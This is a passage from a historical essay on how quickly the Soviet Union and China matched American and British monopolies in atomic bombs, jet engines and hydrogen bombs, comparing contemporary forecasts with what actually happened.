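The trust had bought up 97% of the known uranium deposits, but it failed because few people had looked for the metal and much more remained to be found. Before the war, uranium was used mainly in a yellow pigment, so geologists had little reason to search for it, and most people assumed it was rare. When governments began to search seriously, they found it in many other geological settings. The Soviets already knew of the Jáchymov mine in Czechoslovakia but did not expect much from it. In 1946 they discovered very large deposits nearby in the Erzgebirge, the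 mountains on the German side of the border, in their own occupation zone.

The Soviets were also willing to mine very poor ore. In 1949 the Central Asian mining organisation processed 407,500 tons of ore to get 200 tons of uranium, about half a kilogram per ton. This took a lot of labour. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people in the atomic project, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. The whole Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 at its peak.

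The trust still slowed the Soviets. Gordin says the uranium shortage significantly hampered them, though he does not estimate the delay. A Moscow plant had started producing graphite for the experimental reactor by August 1945, and the reactor started 16 months later, once there was enough uranium metal. These dates suggest that the shortage after Hiroshima delayed the reactor by at most about 16 months, and probably by less, since the graphite also took time to make. Much of that delay would have carried over to reactor A, because its engineers needed measurements from the experimental reactor. The shortage probably added little delay after that, since the Soviets went from first reactor to first bomb about as fast as the Americans had.

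Kurchatov was short of uranium, and a reactor moderated with heavy water needs less than a tenth as much of it as one moderated with graphite. But the Soviets also lacked heavy water, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. The Wilson Center reports that Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

### What the Americans and others had published

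Soviet physicists could learn from published research, without help from spies, that a bomb might be possible. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium atoms released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Rudolf Peierls, a German physicist working in Birmingham, published a way to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain such a reaction. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich used Peierls's paper to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of nuclear fuel. The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted their work before they could publish the result.

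In 1940 American physicists reported in *Physical Review* that they had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The Soviets took no notice of the article, and so did not benefit from it, until 1943, when they went back to it after reading their spies' reports on plutonium.

The most famous publication was the Smyth Report, the American government's account of how it had built the bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote it, and the government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Groves commissioned it because thousands of scientists were about to leave the project and he could not stop them talking. Publishing the general outline made clear what they could discuss, so he could prosecute anyone who revealed more. The report described how the Americans had separated uranium isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium, but left out implosion and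 some other technical details.

The original version of the Smyth Report said that by-products of the reaction had nearly stopped the American production reactors from working, a problem called poisoning. Censors deleted the sentence from the next edition, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

Shamberg says that the report led the Soviets to choose gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through very fine filters, as their main enrichment method. Ord thinks it was of little use to them except to confirm what spies had already reported. On either view, it did little to hasten the 1949 test, because the first bomb did not use enriched uranium. The report mattered more as a substitute for espionage, because Soviet physicists would have read about plutonium in it before the end of 1945 even if the spies had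 supplied nothing.

### German specialists

About 200 German specialists went to the Soviet Union after the war, and by the end of 1948 there were about 300 Germans there, including skilled workers. Steury thinks American analysts should have taken this expertise more seriously, because he believes Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. That claim about Heisenberg is hard to reconcile with Holloway's account, in which the whole German project had perhaps 1,000 people and Heisenberg was still unclear about how much nuclear fuel a bomb needed when he heard about Hiroshima.

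Most of the Germans in Soviet hands worked on uranium enrichment, which came too late for the first bomb. Kikoin once asked some of them to look at his failing diffusion plant. They spent a couple of days there and said that in Germany they could only have dreamed of such a thing, but they could not help. Soviet managers kept all the Germans away from weapon design.

Nikolaus Riehl made the most important contribution. He had produced uranium metal in Germany, and he and his colleagues helped the plant at Elektrostal make it for Kurchatov's reactors. Soviet specialists later boasted that they had solved the problem of making the metal in six months, compared with 23 in the United States. The Germans are more likely to have saved several months than the full 17, because a Soviet institute had already made a one-kilogram ingot in December 1944 and Kurchatov had the stolen American reports on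 uranium chemistry. After the 1949 test, Riehl became the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour.

### Hiroshima and Stalin's priority

Stalin knew about the American bomb well before Hiroshima, but he gave his own project little priority. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July, six days before the actual date, and that they expected a yield equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Soviet leaders still felt no urgency. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned the laboratory project into an emergency national effort.

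Hiroshima is the clearest case of a demonstration effect in the history of the bomb. It showed Stalin what one bomb could do to a city, and he expected the Americans to use that power to dictate terms to him. This is not quite the effect that theory suggests. Ord compares a bomb project to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins. Governments hesitate to spend heavily when they do not know how much will be enough, and proof that a bomb works removes much of that doubt. But Stalin's spies had been telling him since 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

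After the war, many American scientists argued that the only real secret had been whether the bomb would work. Groves and other generals replied that a rival would still have to learn countless industrial tricks. Wellerstein thinks both sides have a point. The Soviet case fits this view well, since Hiroshima led Stalin to commit to building a bomb at once, but his engineers then needed four years of industrial work.

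The August decree put Beria in charge of a special committee that could give binding orders to every ministry. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the plutonium complex in the Urals in 1947 and 1948. At the enrichment plant, a prisoner who did 151% of a day's quota could count that day as three days of his sentence. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, Holloway writes that the Soviet system could "mobilize resources on a massive scale" and direct them into one project.

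The Soviet project missed its own deadlines. A decree of June 1946 required the first experimental bombs by 1 September 1947, and Beria later had to tell Stalin that this was impossible. The first test came 24 months after the deadline. If the deadline counts as a forecast, the project took 2.7 times as long as its managers predicted, though it still finished sooner than the Americans watching it expected.

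Threats did not solve every technical problem. Beria gave the diffusion plant's staff three months to make it work and hinted at prison if they failed, but the plant still could not enrich uranium enough for a weapon by itself. Breakdowns closed reactor A from January to the end of March 1949. Holloway remembers the closure lasting a year, but Shamberg's dates are more detailed and fit better with the Soviet bomb test that August.

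### What would have delayed the test until 1953

The table below gives estimates of when the first Soviet test would have happened if one cause had been missing and the others had stayed the same. For comparison, the CIA's most probable date was mid-1953.

| Missing cause | Estimated delay | First Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report | little or none | 1949 |
| German specialists | several months | by mid-1950 |
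| German uranium oxide | up to 1 year | by August 1950 |
| Espionage | 1 to 2 years | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| Eastern European ore | up to 20 months | by April 1951 |
| Stalin's crash programme | 3 to 6 years | September 1952 to September 1955 |

The estimate for ore comes from mining figures. By the end of 1947, six months before reactor A started, the mines of Eastern Europe and Central Asia had together supplied about 335 tons of uranium. Central Asia alone would have needed about 20 months longer, until the end of August 1949, to produce as much. The 20 months is an upper limit, because reactor A may not have needed all that uranium and Stalin would have sent more people to mine elsewhere.

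For the crash programme, the table uses Groves's forecast of seven to ten years at a peacetime pace, counted from September 1945. Britain's programme provides a rough check on that forecast. Britain had helped to build the American bomb and had a share in the uranium trust, and Fuchs led the theoretical work at its atomic research centre until 1949. But it did not make an effort on the Soviet scale, and it did not test a bomb until 1952.

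Stalin's decision to put the bomb first is therefore the only cause without which the CIA's forecast would probably have been about right. The agency expected a shortage of ore to delay the bomb, but even without the Eastern European mines, the test would probably have come about two years before mid-1953. Stalin's decision and the ore supply are hard to separate completely, because if he had not made the bomb a priority, nobody would have sent 300,000 people to find and dig uranium.

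## Jet engines, from the British sales of 1946 to China's turbofans

In September 1946, the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union ten of the most powerful jet engines in the world. Britain refused to sell the manufacturing rights, but about three years later Soviet fighter squadrons were flying with copies. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China a more modern engine, along with the manufacturing rights and the machinery. Chinese factories could not make that engine by themselves until 2013.

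### How a turbojet works

A turbojet takes in air at the front, and a compressor squeezes it to several times its original pressure. Fuel burns continuously in the compressed air. The hot gas drives a turbine, a wheel with blades around its rim, and rushes out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. The turbine turns the shaft that drives the compressor, so the engine keeps running as long as it has fuel. In a turbofan, which most modern jets use, the turbine also drives a fan at the front that sends some of the air around the hot core.

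Early engines had one of two kinds of compressor. A centrifugal compressor flings the air outwards from a spinning disc. It is sturdy and fairly easy to build, but it makes the engine wide. An axial compressor pushes the air straight back through rows of small blades. The resulting engine is slimmer and more efficient, but harder to design.

The turbine blades are the hardest part to make. They sit in the burning gas and spin thousands of times a minute, and a blade small enough to hold in one hand can pull on its disc with a force of several tons. Hot metal slowly stretches under that load, which engineers call creep, and a blade that has stretched too far rubs against the casing or breaks. But hotter gas gives more thrust from an engine of the same size, so designers always want to run the turbine hotter than the metal can easily stand.

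### Two inventors and no monopoly

Britain and Germany developed the jet engine separately. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for his first patent in January 1930, and Hans von Ohain, a physics student at Göttingen, received his in 1934, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*. Whittle's patent resembled one a Frenchman had obtained years earlier. Independent rediscovery was likely because engineers everywhere knew the limits of the piston engine and were looking for a replacement.

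Von Ohain's engine first flew in August 1939 and Whittle's in May 1941. The first British squadron of Meteor jet fighters went into action in July 1944, according to *Hold on to your shovel, it’s time to clear the snow!*, a museum article from Canada's Ingenium. Germany's Messerschmitt Me 262 began attacking Allied aircraft the same month.

In 1946 Britain had a lead over the Soviet Union in jet engines, but not a monopoly. The Soviet Union had captured German engines at the end of the war and put two models, the Junkers 004 and the BMW 003, into production. Both had axial compressors, but they wore out quickly because Germany had lacked the rare metals needed for heat-resistant alloys. The first Soviet jet fighters flew with these engines in April 1946.

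### Britain sells the Nene

The Rolls-Royce Nene first ran in October 1944, less than six months after its designers started work. It had a centrifugal compressor and produced 5,000 pounds of thrust, more than any other engine of its time. In the spring of 1946 Moscow asked to buy Nenes and Derwents, a smaller Rolls-Royce engine, and the right to manufacture both. Clement Attlee's Labour government classified the manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them. It also withheld the export licence for the engines for several months. But Britain was deep in debt and needed Soviet timber, and Moscow threatened that a refusal would damage relations, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*.

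Attlee gave way in the autumn of 1946. His government permitted the sale of ten Nenes that September and 15 more in March 1947, as the Minister of Supply, George Strauss, later told Parliament (Hansard, 1948). With 30 Derwents, the total came to 55 engines. Rolls-Royce shipped them between December 1946 and January 1948. Two Soviet inspectors checked final assembly, testing and packing for part of 1947, according to a written answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1948). Strauss's deputy defended the sale on the grounds that the Nene was on the "Open" list and that refusing a licence would have gone against export policy (Hansard, 1948). Makers could publish the performance of engines on this list, but the drawings and manufacturing data normally stayed secret. The government stopped all further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union in March 1948.

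### Predictions of how fast the Soviets could copy it

The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, made the most specific forecast, warning Attlee that the Soviets might be producing copies in as little as three to five years. The technical experts were less worried. The Air Ministry passed on Rolls-Royce's confidence that it could stay "several steps ahead" of any country that bought its engines. Arthur Woodburn, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply when the sale began, later told Parliament that the ministry's experts had thought it "quite impossible" for the Soviets to learn anything new from the engines (Hansard, 1951).

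The Soviets built the engine into the MiG-15, a swept-wing fighter whose prototype first flew on 30 December 1947. According to Smithsonian magazine, Soviet technicians had installed exact copies of the Nene in the first MiG-15s 18 months after the first shipment, or about June 1948, and whole squadrons followed six months later. But in Hansard (1953), A. R. W. Low, a minister in the Conservative government that succeeded Attlee's, said that the MiG-15 had reached squadrons by October 1949, when Soviet factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. Low's later date is more believable because he was attacking Labour for the sale and had reason to make the copying look fast.

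The table scores Bevin's forecast from September 1946, when the government gave its first permission.

| End point | Date | Error in months (3-year forecast) | Error in months (5-year forecast) | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the first MiG-15s | June 1948 | −15 | −39 | 0.58 and 0.35 |
| Copies in quantity production and in squadrons | October 1949 | +1 | −23 | 1.03 and 0.62 |

Bevin warned about production, so October 1949 is the fairer end point, and the shortest time in his range was almost exactly right. His forecast was more accurate than that of the ministry's engineers, who expected the Soviets to gain nothing.

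American critics warned against the sale without naming a date. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told the British ambassador that it was "not only unwise but unnecessary". Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, said it might have "rather grave implications" for American security. MiG-15s appeared over Korea in November 1950 and flew about 100 miles per hour faster than the American F-80C. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that the Soviet engine was a marked improvement on the one Britain had sold, and better than any American jet engine. The British examined captured parts and confirmed that the engines were copies of the Nene and that the Soviets had modified some to produce more thrust.

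By 1953 some British politicians were overestimating the Soviets instead. A Conservative councillor told a party conference that a modification made in a British factory appeared on Soviet engines within a month. He admitted this was hearsay, and his own party's Minister of Supply, Duncan Sandys, rejected the claim in Parliament (Hansard, 1953).

Sandys estimated the damage from the sale at two years of development work. Low supported this with an official estimate that Britain had led by about five years in 1946 and by three years or less in 1949. That estimate implies that the Soviets would have matched the Nene in about 1951 without British help, rather than in 1949. Smithsonian magazine argues that the Soviet fighter would have had no realistic chance of air superiority over Korea without a British engine. Sandys's figure supports a weaker conclusion, because a two-year delay would have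 brought a comparable MiG-15 into squadrons around October 1951, after the worst surprise of the air war but 21 months before the armistice.

### Why the copying worked

Soviet engineers took the engines apart, measured the pieces and analysed the metals. They produced metric drawings of the Derwent fairly quickly, but had more trouble with Nimonic 80, the nickel-chromium alloy that Rolls-Royce used to resist creep. They found a substitute that was strong enough at high temperature but still crept. They were testing their first Derwent copy by 31 December 1947, a year after the first British delivery. Its combustion chambers soon cracked because the fuel burned unevenly.

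These were serious problems, but a large metal industry could solve them by trial and error. The Nene's turbine blades were solid pieces of a single alloy, so a chemist and a machinist with a sample had most of the information they needed. The Soviets also had practice at copying foreign machines. They had kept three American B-29 bombers that made emergency landings in Siberia in 1944, and within three years they had built copies that included even the ashtrays American crews had added.

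Argentina had the same engine and did much less with it. Britain delivered Nenes and Derwents there to pay off war debts, and President Juan Perón hired Kurt Tank, who had designed one of Germany's best wartime fighters. Sirrs's *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* describes the result, the Pulqui-II, as roughly equivalent to the MiG-15. It first flew with a Nene in June 1950. The Argentines tried to make as much of the aircraft as they could at home, apart from the engine, but shoddy parts and inexperienced technicians hampered the work. They lost three prototypes in crashes, and in 1956 the air force chose an American fighter instead. Egypt later tried to develop its own engine by hiring Ferdinand Brandner, who had developed engines for both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and some 250 German and Austrian specialists. Their engine ran on a test stand in June 1963, but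 technical difficulties ended the project.

Even in the 1940s, having the engine helped a follower only if it had a strong industry and a government determined to use it. In 1953 the Labour MP George Wigg told Parliament that the engineers he had consulted all agreed that the real secret was the "know-how", which the Soviets could not get "even if they got the engine". They were wrong about the Nene, since copies of it had been used in combat over Korea for more than two years, though their argument would have been a good forecast for the engines of the 1970s.

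### The engine that Britain did not sell

Rolls-Royce stayed ahead for a few years. By May 1953, British makers were already abandoning centrifugal engines like the Nene (The Spectator, 1953). The Nene's replacement was the axial-flow Avon, which Rolls-Royce also supplied for a new version of the Comet, the first jet airliner. The United States objected when Britain planned to export these Comets. *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (Engel, 2000) explains that Soviet bombers lacked the range and power to hit targets in North America because they had no such engines. American officials feared that Soviet agents would steal an Avon from a foreign airline.

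The British offered safeguards. British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for an engine's first 18 months, and any spare engines abroad would stay in British-owned buildings. Officials also considered chaining the spares to the floor and having an embassy official hold the key.

The Soviets turned out not to need the secret that the quarrel was about. At the May Day parade of 1954, large new bombers flew over Moscow with axial engines that appeared to be far more powerful than the Comet's Avons. Rolls-Royce had hoped to stay several steps ahead, but less than eight years after the first sale, the Soviets had closed this second gap without a British engine to copy.

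Britain lost its lead in jet airliners for a different reason, because it had to spend years redesigning the Comet. The Comet had entered service in May 1952, but two broke up in flight in early 1954 because of metal fatigue, and the Air Ministry grounded the rest. The British had not expected American jetliners to carry passengers before 1957, and they were right, since the Boeing 707 entered service in October 1958.

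### Why later engines were harder to copy

Knowledge of jet engines continued to spread among established manufacturers. Around 1990 the National Academies judged that no aircraft or engine firm could hold a technical lead indefinitely, because know-how spread through sales, licences, publications and competing research. Newcomers gained much less from these sources, largely because of changes in the turbine blade.

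In a modern engine, the gas that reaches the turbine can be a few hundred degrees hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because manufacturers grow each one as a single crystal, cool it from inside and coat it. Ordinary cast metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperature it tends to creep and crack along the boundaries between them, which a single crystal doesn't have. To make a single-crystal blade, the foundry pours molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mould and slowly lowers the mould out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one through into the blade. The American company Pratt & Whitney put single-crystal blades into airline service in 1982.

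A ceramic core inside the mould leaves winding channels for cooling air, and workers dissolve it once the metal has set. They then drill rows of tiny holes through the surface so that cooler air flows out and forms a film over the blade. Finally, they coat the blade with a thin metal layer that resists corrosion and a ceramic layer that insulates the metal. The ceramic has to stay attached while the blade heats and cools thousands of times.

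A rival with a finished blade can measure its shape and analyse its alloy, as the Soviets did with the Nene, but cannot tell from the blade alone how fast the foundry lowered the mould, how it kept the core from shifting, or which castings it rejected. The manufacturer may have learned these things over years of scrapping bad blades. Some of this knowledge is written down, and a spy could steal it, but some is the tacit knowledge of the people who run the furnaces.

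Making an engine reliable takes still longer. Andrea and Mauro Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. If that figure is the risk per flight, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure to be 95% sure that its engine's risk is lower, because an engine with a 0.1% risk would have about a 5% chance of completing that many. After each design change, the manufacturer may have to establish reliability again. Civil regulators also require makers to run a new engine for long periods at high power, fire birds into it, and break off a fan blade at full speed to show that the casing will hold the pieces. An established company can also learn from failures across thousands of engines in service, which a newcomer doesn't have.

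Making turbofan parts also requires machine tools that can cut along five or seven axes. In *Powering Proliferation*, Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues found that Chinese aerospace firms still had to import the most complex machine tools from countries including Germany, Japan and Italy. Russia, which had inherited a complete engine industry, imported 80 to 90% of its machine tools between 2009 and 2019. Holderness and colleagues conclude that Russia kept its knowledge after the Soviet collapse but lost production capacity, while China had the resources but lacked the knowledge.

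### China and the Spey

China had already built a descendant of the Nene, the WP-5. This was the improved Soviet version of the engine, which Chinese factories made under Soviet license in the 1950s. China was poor and had almost no experience with jet engines, but it had Soviet help and the design was fairly simple.

In 1976, Rolls-Royce licensed the Spey, a turbofan for ground-attack aircraft, to China. Holderness and colleagues report that people expected Chinese production to start in about ten years, but the production line did not deliver a home-grown engine until 2013. Measured from 1976, the wait was 37 years, which gives a forecast error of about +324 months and a ratio of 3.7. They also describe the wait as 30 years, which would give a ratio of 3.

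Technical difficulty explains only part of that delay. Western governments imposed arms embargoes after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, although Britain interpreted its own loosely enough that Rolls-Royce kept exporting the Spey for a while. For much of the period, China also spent less on the engine and pursued it less urgently than Stalin had the MiG-15. But China's shorter lag in marine gas turbines, which use similar but less complex technology, suggests that technical difficulty mattered a great deal. Holderness and colleagues put that lag at about 15 years, compared with roughly 30 for jet engines.

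### The WS-10 and the WS-15

China's main fighter engine is the WS-10, or Taihang. By the usual account, work on it began in the late 1980s, and Holderness and colleagues say that its designers drew on technology reverse-engineered from Russian Su-27 fighters. China first made the engine's name public at the Zhuhai airshow in 2006, according to CCTV News' *从“太行”到“天山” 中国军用动力再上新台阶* (2026). Chinese factories still could not meet the air force's needs, and imports of Russia's AL-31F engine rose from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011. The J-20 stealth fighter also used Russian engines at first. A version with Chinese engines made its public debut only in 2021 (Li, *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*, 2026), more than thirty years after work on the WS-10 began.

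Chinese engineers started the WS-15 in the late 1990s to give the J-20 more thrust. The most powerful versions of the WS-10 reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, while the target for the WS-15 is 40,000. The extra thrust should let the aircraft fly supersonically for long periods without an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. According to the Chinese engine expert Liu Daxiang, the WS-15 first flew on a J-20 in 2022, about 25 years after the programme began.

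It is still unclear whether the WS-15 is in regular service. Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, identified WS-10-series engines on the two upgraded J-20s that had appeared at the Zhuhai airshow by 4 December 2026. This could mean the WS-15 has problems, or that China considers the latest WS-10 good enough. A few days later, China's state engine company exhibited a new high-thrust turbofan, the Tianshan, with single-crystal turbine blades. Chinese state television said the Tianshan was already flying in advanced fighters, but Liang (2026), in *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards*, notes that officials had not confirmed which ones. The Tianshan may be the WS-15 under its public name, although Liang does not make that connection.

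The American F-22 entered service in 2005 with engines that could sustain supersonic flight, the capability China wants from the WS-15. If the WS-15 is only now entering service, China's lag is about 21 years, and if it is not yet in service, the lag is still growing.

China had access to foreign engines and secrets during these decades, including the Spey's production machinery and hundreds of Russian engines. An American court convicted Xiaoqing Zheng over stolen trade secrets about turbine seals, and the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun targeted experts at Western aerospace companies. Holderness and colleagues found that China had failed to turn the stolen information into competitive engines, and that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. They quote the defence analyst David Markov, who blames a lack of the know-how "that comes from apprenticeship programs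 and decades of specialized experience". In 2017, Chinese analysts similarly argued that imitating foreign engines had held the country back because it had not built up its own technical knowledge.

Outside forecasts about the WS-10 and WS-15 have mostly predicted difficulty without giving dates, so their timing cannot be checked. Sirrs, writing after China had unveiled its first two stealth fighters, predicted that engines would hinder its future fighters. The J-20 depended on Russian engines for years, which supports that prediction. Holderness and colleagues later saw little evidence that China would soon reach parity with the West, and the engines on the J-20s at Zhuhai are consistent with that judgement. These difficulties did not stop China from equipping a large fleet of modern fighters with an engine that was behind the best American ones and had a shorter life, but was available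 in quantity.

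## The hydrogen bomb, 1950 to 1968

The United States exploded the first hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, at a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion on 12 August 1953, and one that worked on the same principle as Mike on 22 November 1955. The American monopoly therefore lasted just over nine months if the 1953 bomb counts as a hydrogen bomb, and almost 37 months if it does not.

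### Why the first American concept failed

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. Fusion needs extreme heat, which a fission bomb provides. Designers wanted fusion because they expected they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more fuel.

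From 1942 to 1950 the physicist Edward Teller, the weapon's strongest advocate, worked on a concept later known as the classical Super. A fission bomb would heat part of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and fusion would then spread through the rest. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, describe how the concept failed, using a history that Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 and the government later partly declassified.

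The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant calculated in 1950 that igniting the deuterium would take "spectacular" amounts of tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. Tritium has to be made in reactors, and the neutrons needed to make one kilogram could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably go out because it would lose heat faster than it produced it. Bethe concluded that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong".

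In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way around both problems by compressing the fusion fuel as well as heating it. In their two-stage design, energy from a fission bomb squeezes a physically separate fusion stage. The Mike test used this design and released more energy than ten million tons of TNT (ten megatons). The device was too heavy to be a usable weapon, weighing about 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment.

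### Nine months or three years

The Soviet bomb of August 1953 had only one stage. It had alternating layers of fission and fusion material, which ordinary explosives squeezed together, so the physicist Andrei Sakharov called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. It yielded 400 kilotons, about 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. Four days before the test, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb.

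American scientists disagreed. A panel under Bethe studied the fallout and concluded in September 1953 that the Soviets had used fusion mainly to boost a fission bomb. York later argued publicly that the device was not equivalent to Mike, and the Soviet test data in Holloway's note *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* support his view. Ordinary explosives are too weak to compress a large amount of fusion fuel, so the design could not produce a much larger explosion. The Americans did not need fusion for a bomb of that size, since they had tested a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons two weeks after Mike.

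*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) argues that this view is too dismissive. Fission supplied about 80% of the Sloika's energy, but it supplied the same share of Mike's. The Sloika also weighed only about 4.5 tons, so an aircraft could carry it. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said of the Soviet device: "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" Soviet designers had a larger version ready by August 1955, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. They never tested it, because their new two-stage bomb needed only about a quarter as much nuclear explosive.

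Americans also had political reasons to care whether the Soviet bomb of 1953 counted as a hydrogen bomb. If it did, that would support Teller's complaint that Robert Oppenheimer and others had wasted an American lead by opposing his work, and if it didn't, their opposition would look wiser.

November 1955 is the better end date for the American monopoly on bombs with no practical limit on their size, the kind Americans had been arguing about since 1949. But the United States never had a monopoly on fusion weapons that an aircraft could carry. It first tested a two-stage bomb with solid fuel, which needs no refrigeration, in March 1954, seven months after the Soviet Sloika test. The Soviets were also the first to drop a two-stage bomb from an aircraft, in the November 1955 test. The first American airdrop followed on 21 May 1956 (Goncharov 1997, *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb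 Construction in the Soviet Union*).

### What Americans predicted

The debate in 1949 and 1950 over whether to build the hydrogen bomb was more about whether it would work than about when the Soviets would have it. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed building it. But in October 1949 they gave a concerted American effort a better than even chance of success within five years, and it succeeded in three.

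Fears about the Soviets grew after Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the Super at Los Alamos, confessed to spying in January 1950. In February General Herbert Loper told the Pentagon that, in the worst case, the Soviets might already be producing thermonuclear weapons. Truman ordered an all-out programme within weeks. The Soviets tested the Sloika three and a half years after Loper's warning, and a two-stage bomb almost six years after it.

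Bethe made the opposite mistake in May 1952. He thought the Americans had reached the two-stage design through a series of accidents, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had taken a similar course. He did not predict when the Soviets would find the design, but their physicists wrote down the two-stage idea less than two years later.

A CIA draft estimate of 2 March, *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through Mid-1955* (1953), said that Soviet thermonuclear field tests were possible by mid-1954 and that it would be unsafe to assume the Soviets would have no workable weapon by mid-1955. The analysts admitted that they had no direct evidence of the size of the American lead.

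In a more specific national estimate, which American intelligence agencies approved on 9 June, the CIA (1953) judged it "very unlikely" that before mid-1954 the Soviets could test a full-scale device based on what Fuchs had told them. The table scores these forecasts against both possible end points, taking "mid" as 1 July.

| Forecast | Error and ratio, August 1953 | Error and ratio, November 1955 |
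|---|---|---|
| March 1953: field tests possible by mid-1954 | −11 months, 0.33 | +17 months, 2.0 |
| March 1953: workable weapon possible by mid-1955 | −23 months, 0.19 | +5 months, 1.2 |
| June 1953: full-scale test very unlikely before mid-1954 | −11 months, 0.17 | +17 months, 2.3 |

The June forecast gave only an earliest date, so it was correct if the monopoly is counted as ending in November 1955. If the monopoly is counted as ending in August 1953, the forecast failed nine weeks after the agencies approved it.

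The wording of the June estimate also makes it harder to fault. The forecast covered only devices based on Fuchs's disclosures, and the Sloika was largely a Soviet idea. The analysts also wrote that the Soviets might test thermonuclear reactions by mid-1953, and that tests based on independent research might occur by mid-1954. The August test fits both statements quite well. But the analysts also reported that the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets were developing thermonuclear weapons at all, about two months before the Soviets tested one.

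### Where the three years went

On 29 December 1951, ten months before Mike, the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered a test of the Sloika for March 1953, according to Physics Today. The nine months between Mike and the Sloika therefore do not measure how fast the Soviets could respond to an American test. The designers missed the March date by about five months.

The American Mike test made the Soviet work more urgent. A month later, Lavrentiy Beria wrote to the project's managers that building the Sloika was "of paramount importance". He also told them, wrongly, that the Americans had tested devices of the same type. Mike therefore encouraged the Soviets to finish the bomb they were already building, but did not point them to a better design.

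Ulam and Teller wrote their joint report on the two-stage bomb on 9 March 1951, and the Americans tested Mike 20 months later. The earliest Soviet record of a two-stage design is a memo by Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich from January 1954, and the Soviets tested their bomb 22 months after that. Both countries took about the same time to get from idea to test, so nearly all of the three-year lag came from the Soviets having the idea later. With the atomic bomb, the Soviets had to wait for plutonium. Any explanation of Soviet speed on the two-stage bomb therefore has to explain how Sakharov's group had the idea by January 1954.

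### What Fuchs gave away

Fuchs had helped the Soviets greatly with the atomic bomb, but he left Los Alamos in June 1946, when the classical Super was still the main concept for a hydrogen bomb. Bethe thought that if the Soviets had followed Fuchs's information, the Americans could "only be happy", because the work would not have produced a bomb. The Soviets did run a research programme on the Super alongside their work on the Sloika.

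Teller replied that the old and new ideas were closer than Bethe allowed. In May 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had applied for a patent on a way to ignite the Super. Radiation from a fission bomb would heat and compress a small amount of fusion fuel. Goncharov, who helped develop the Soviet two-stage bomb, calls this method the prototype of the Teller-Ulam design. According to *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018), the former Soviet intelligence officer Vladimir Barkovsky said at a conference in 1996 that he had collected the idea from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. Barkovsky also showed sketches from the patent.

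The Soviets therefore had an important part of the answer for almost six years before Sakharov and Zeldovich wrote their memo. The Americans had the same patent in their files for nearly five years before Ulam and Teller found their design. De Geer concludes that neither country saw how to put the parts together, because Teller was attached to the Super and Sakharov to the Sloika. Goncharov, in *Thermonuclear Milestones*, rejects the suggestion that either side was slow. He argues that physicists could not have developed such ideas until they could model the processes mathematically, which took years of work.

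The patent may have helped someone on the Soviet side later, as Holloway has said. But it cannot have saved the Soviets much time, because they had it for six years and still did not have the design.

### Did the fallout give away the secret?

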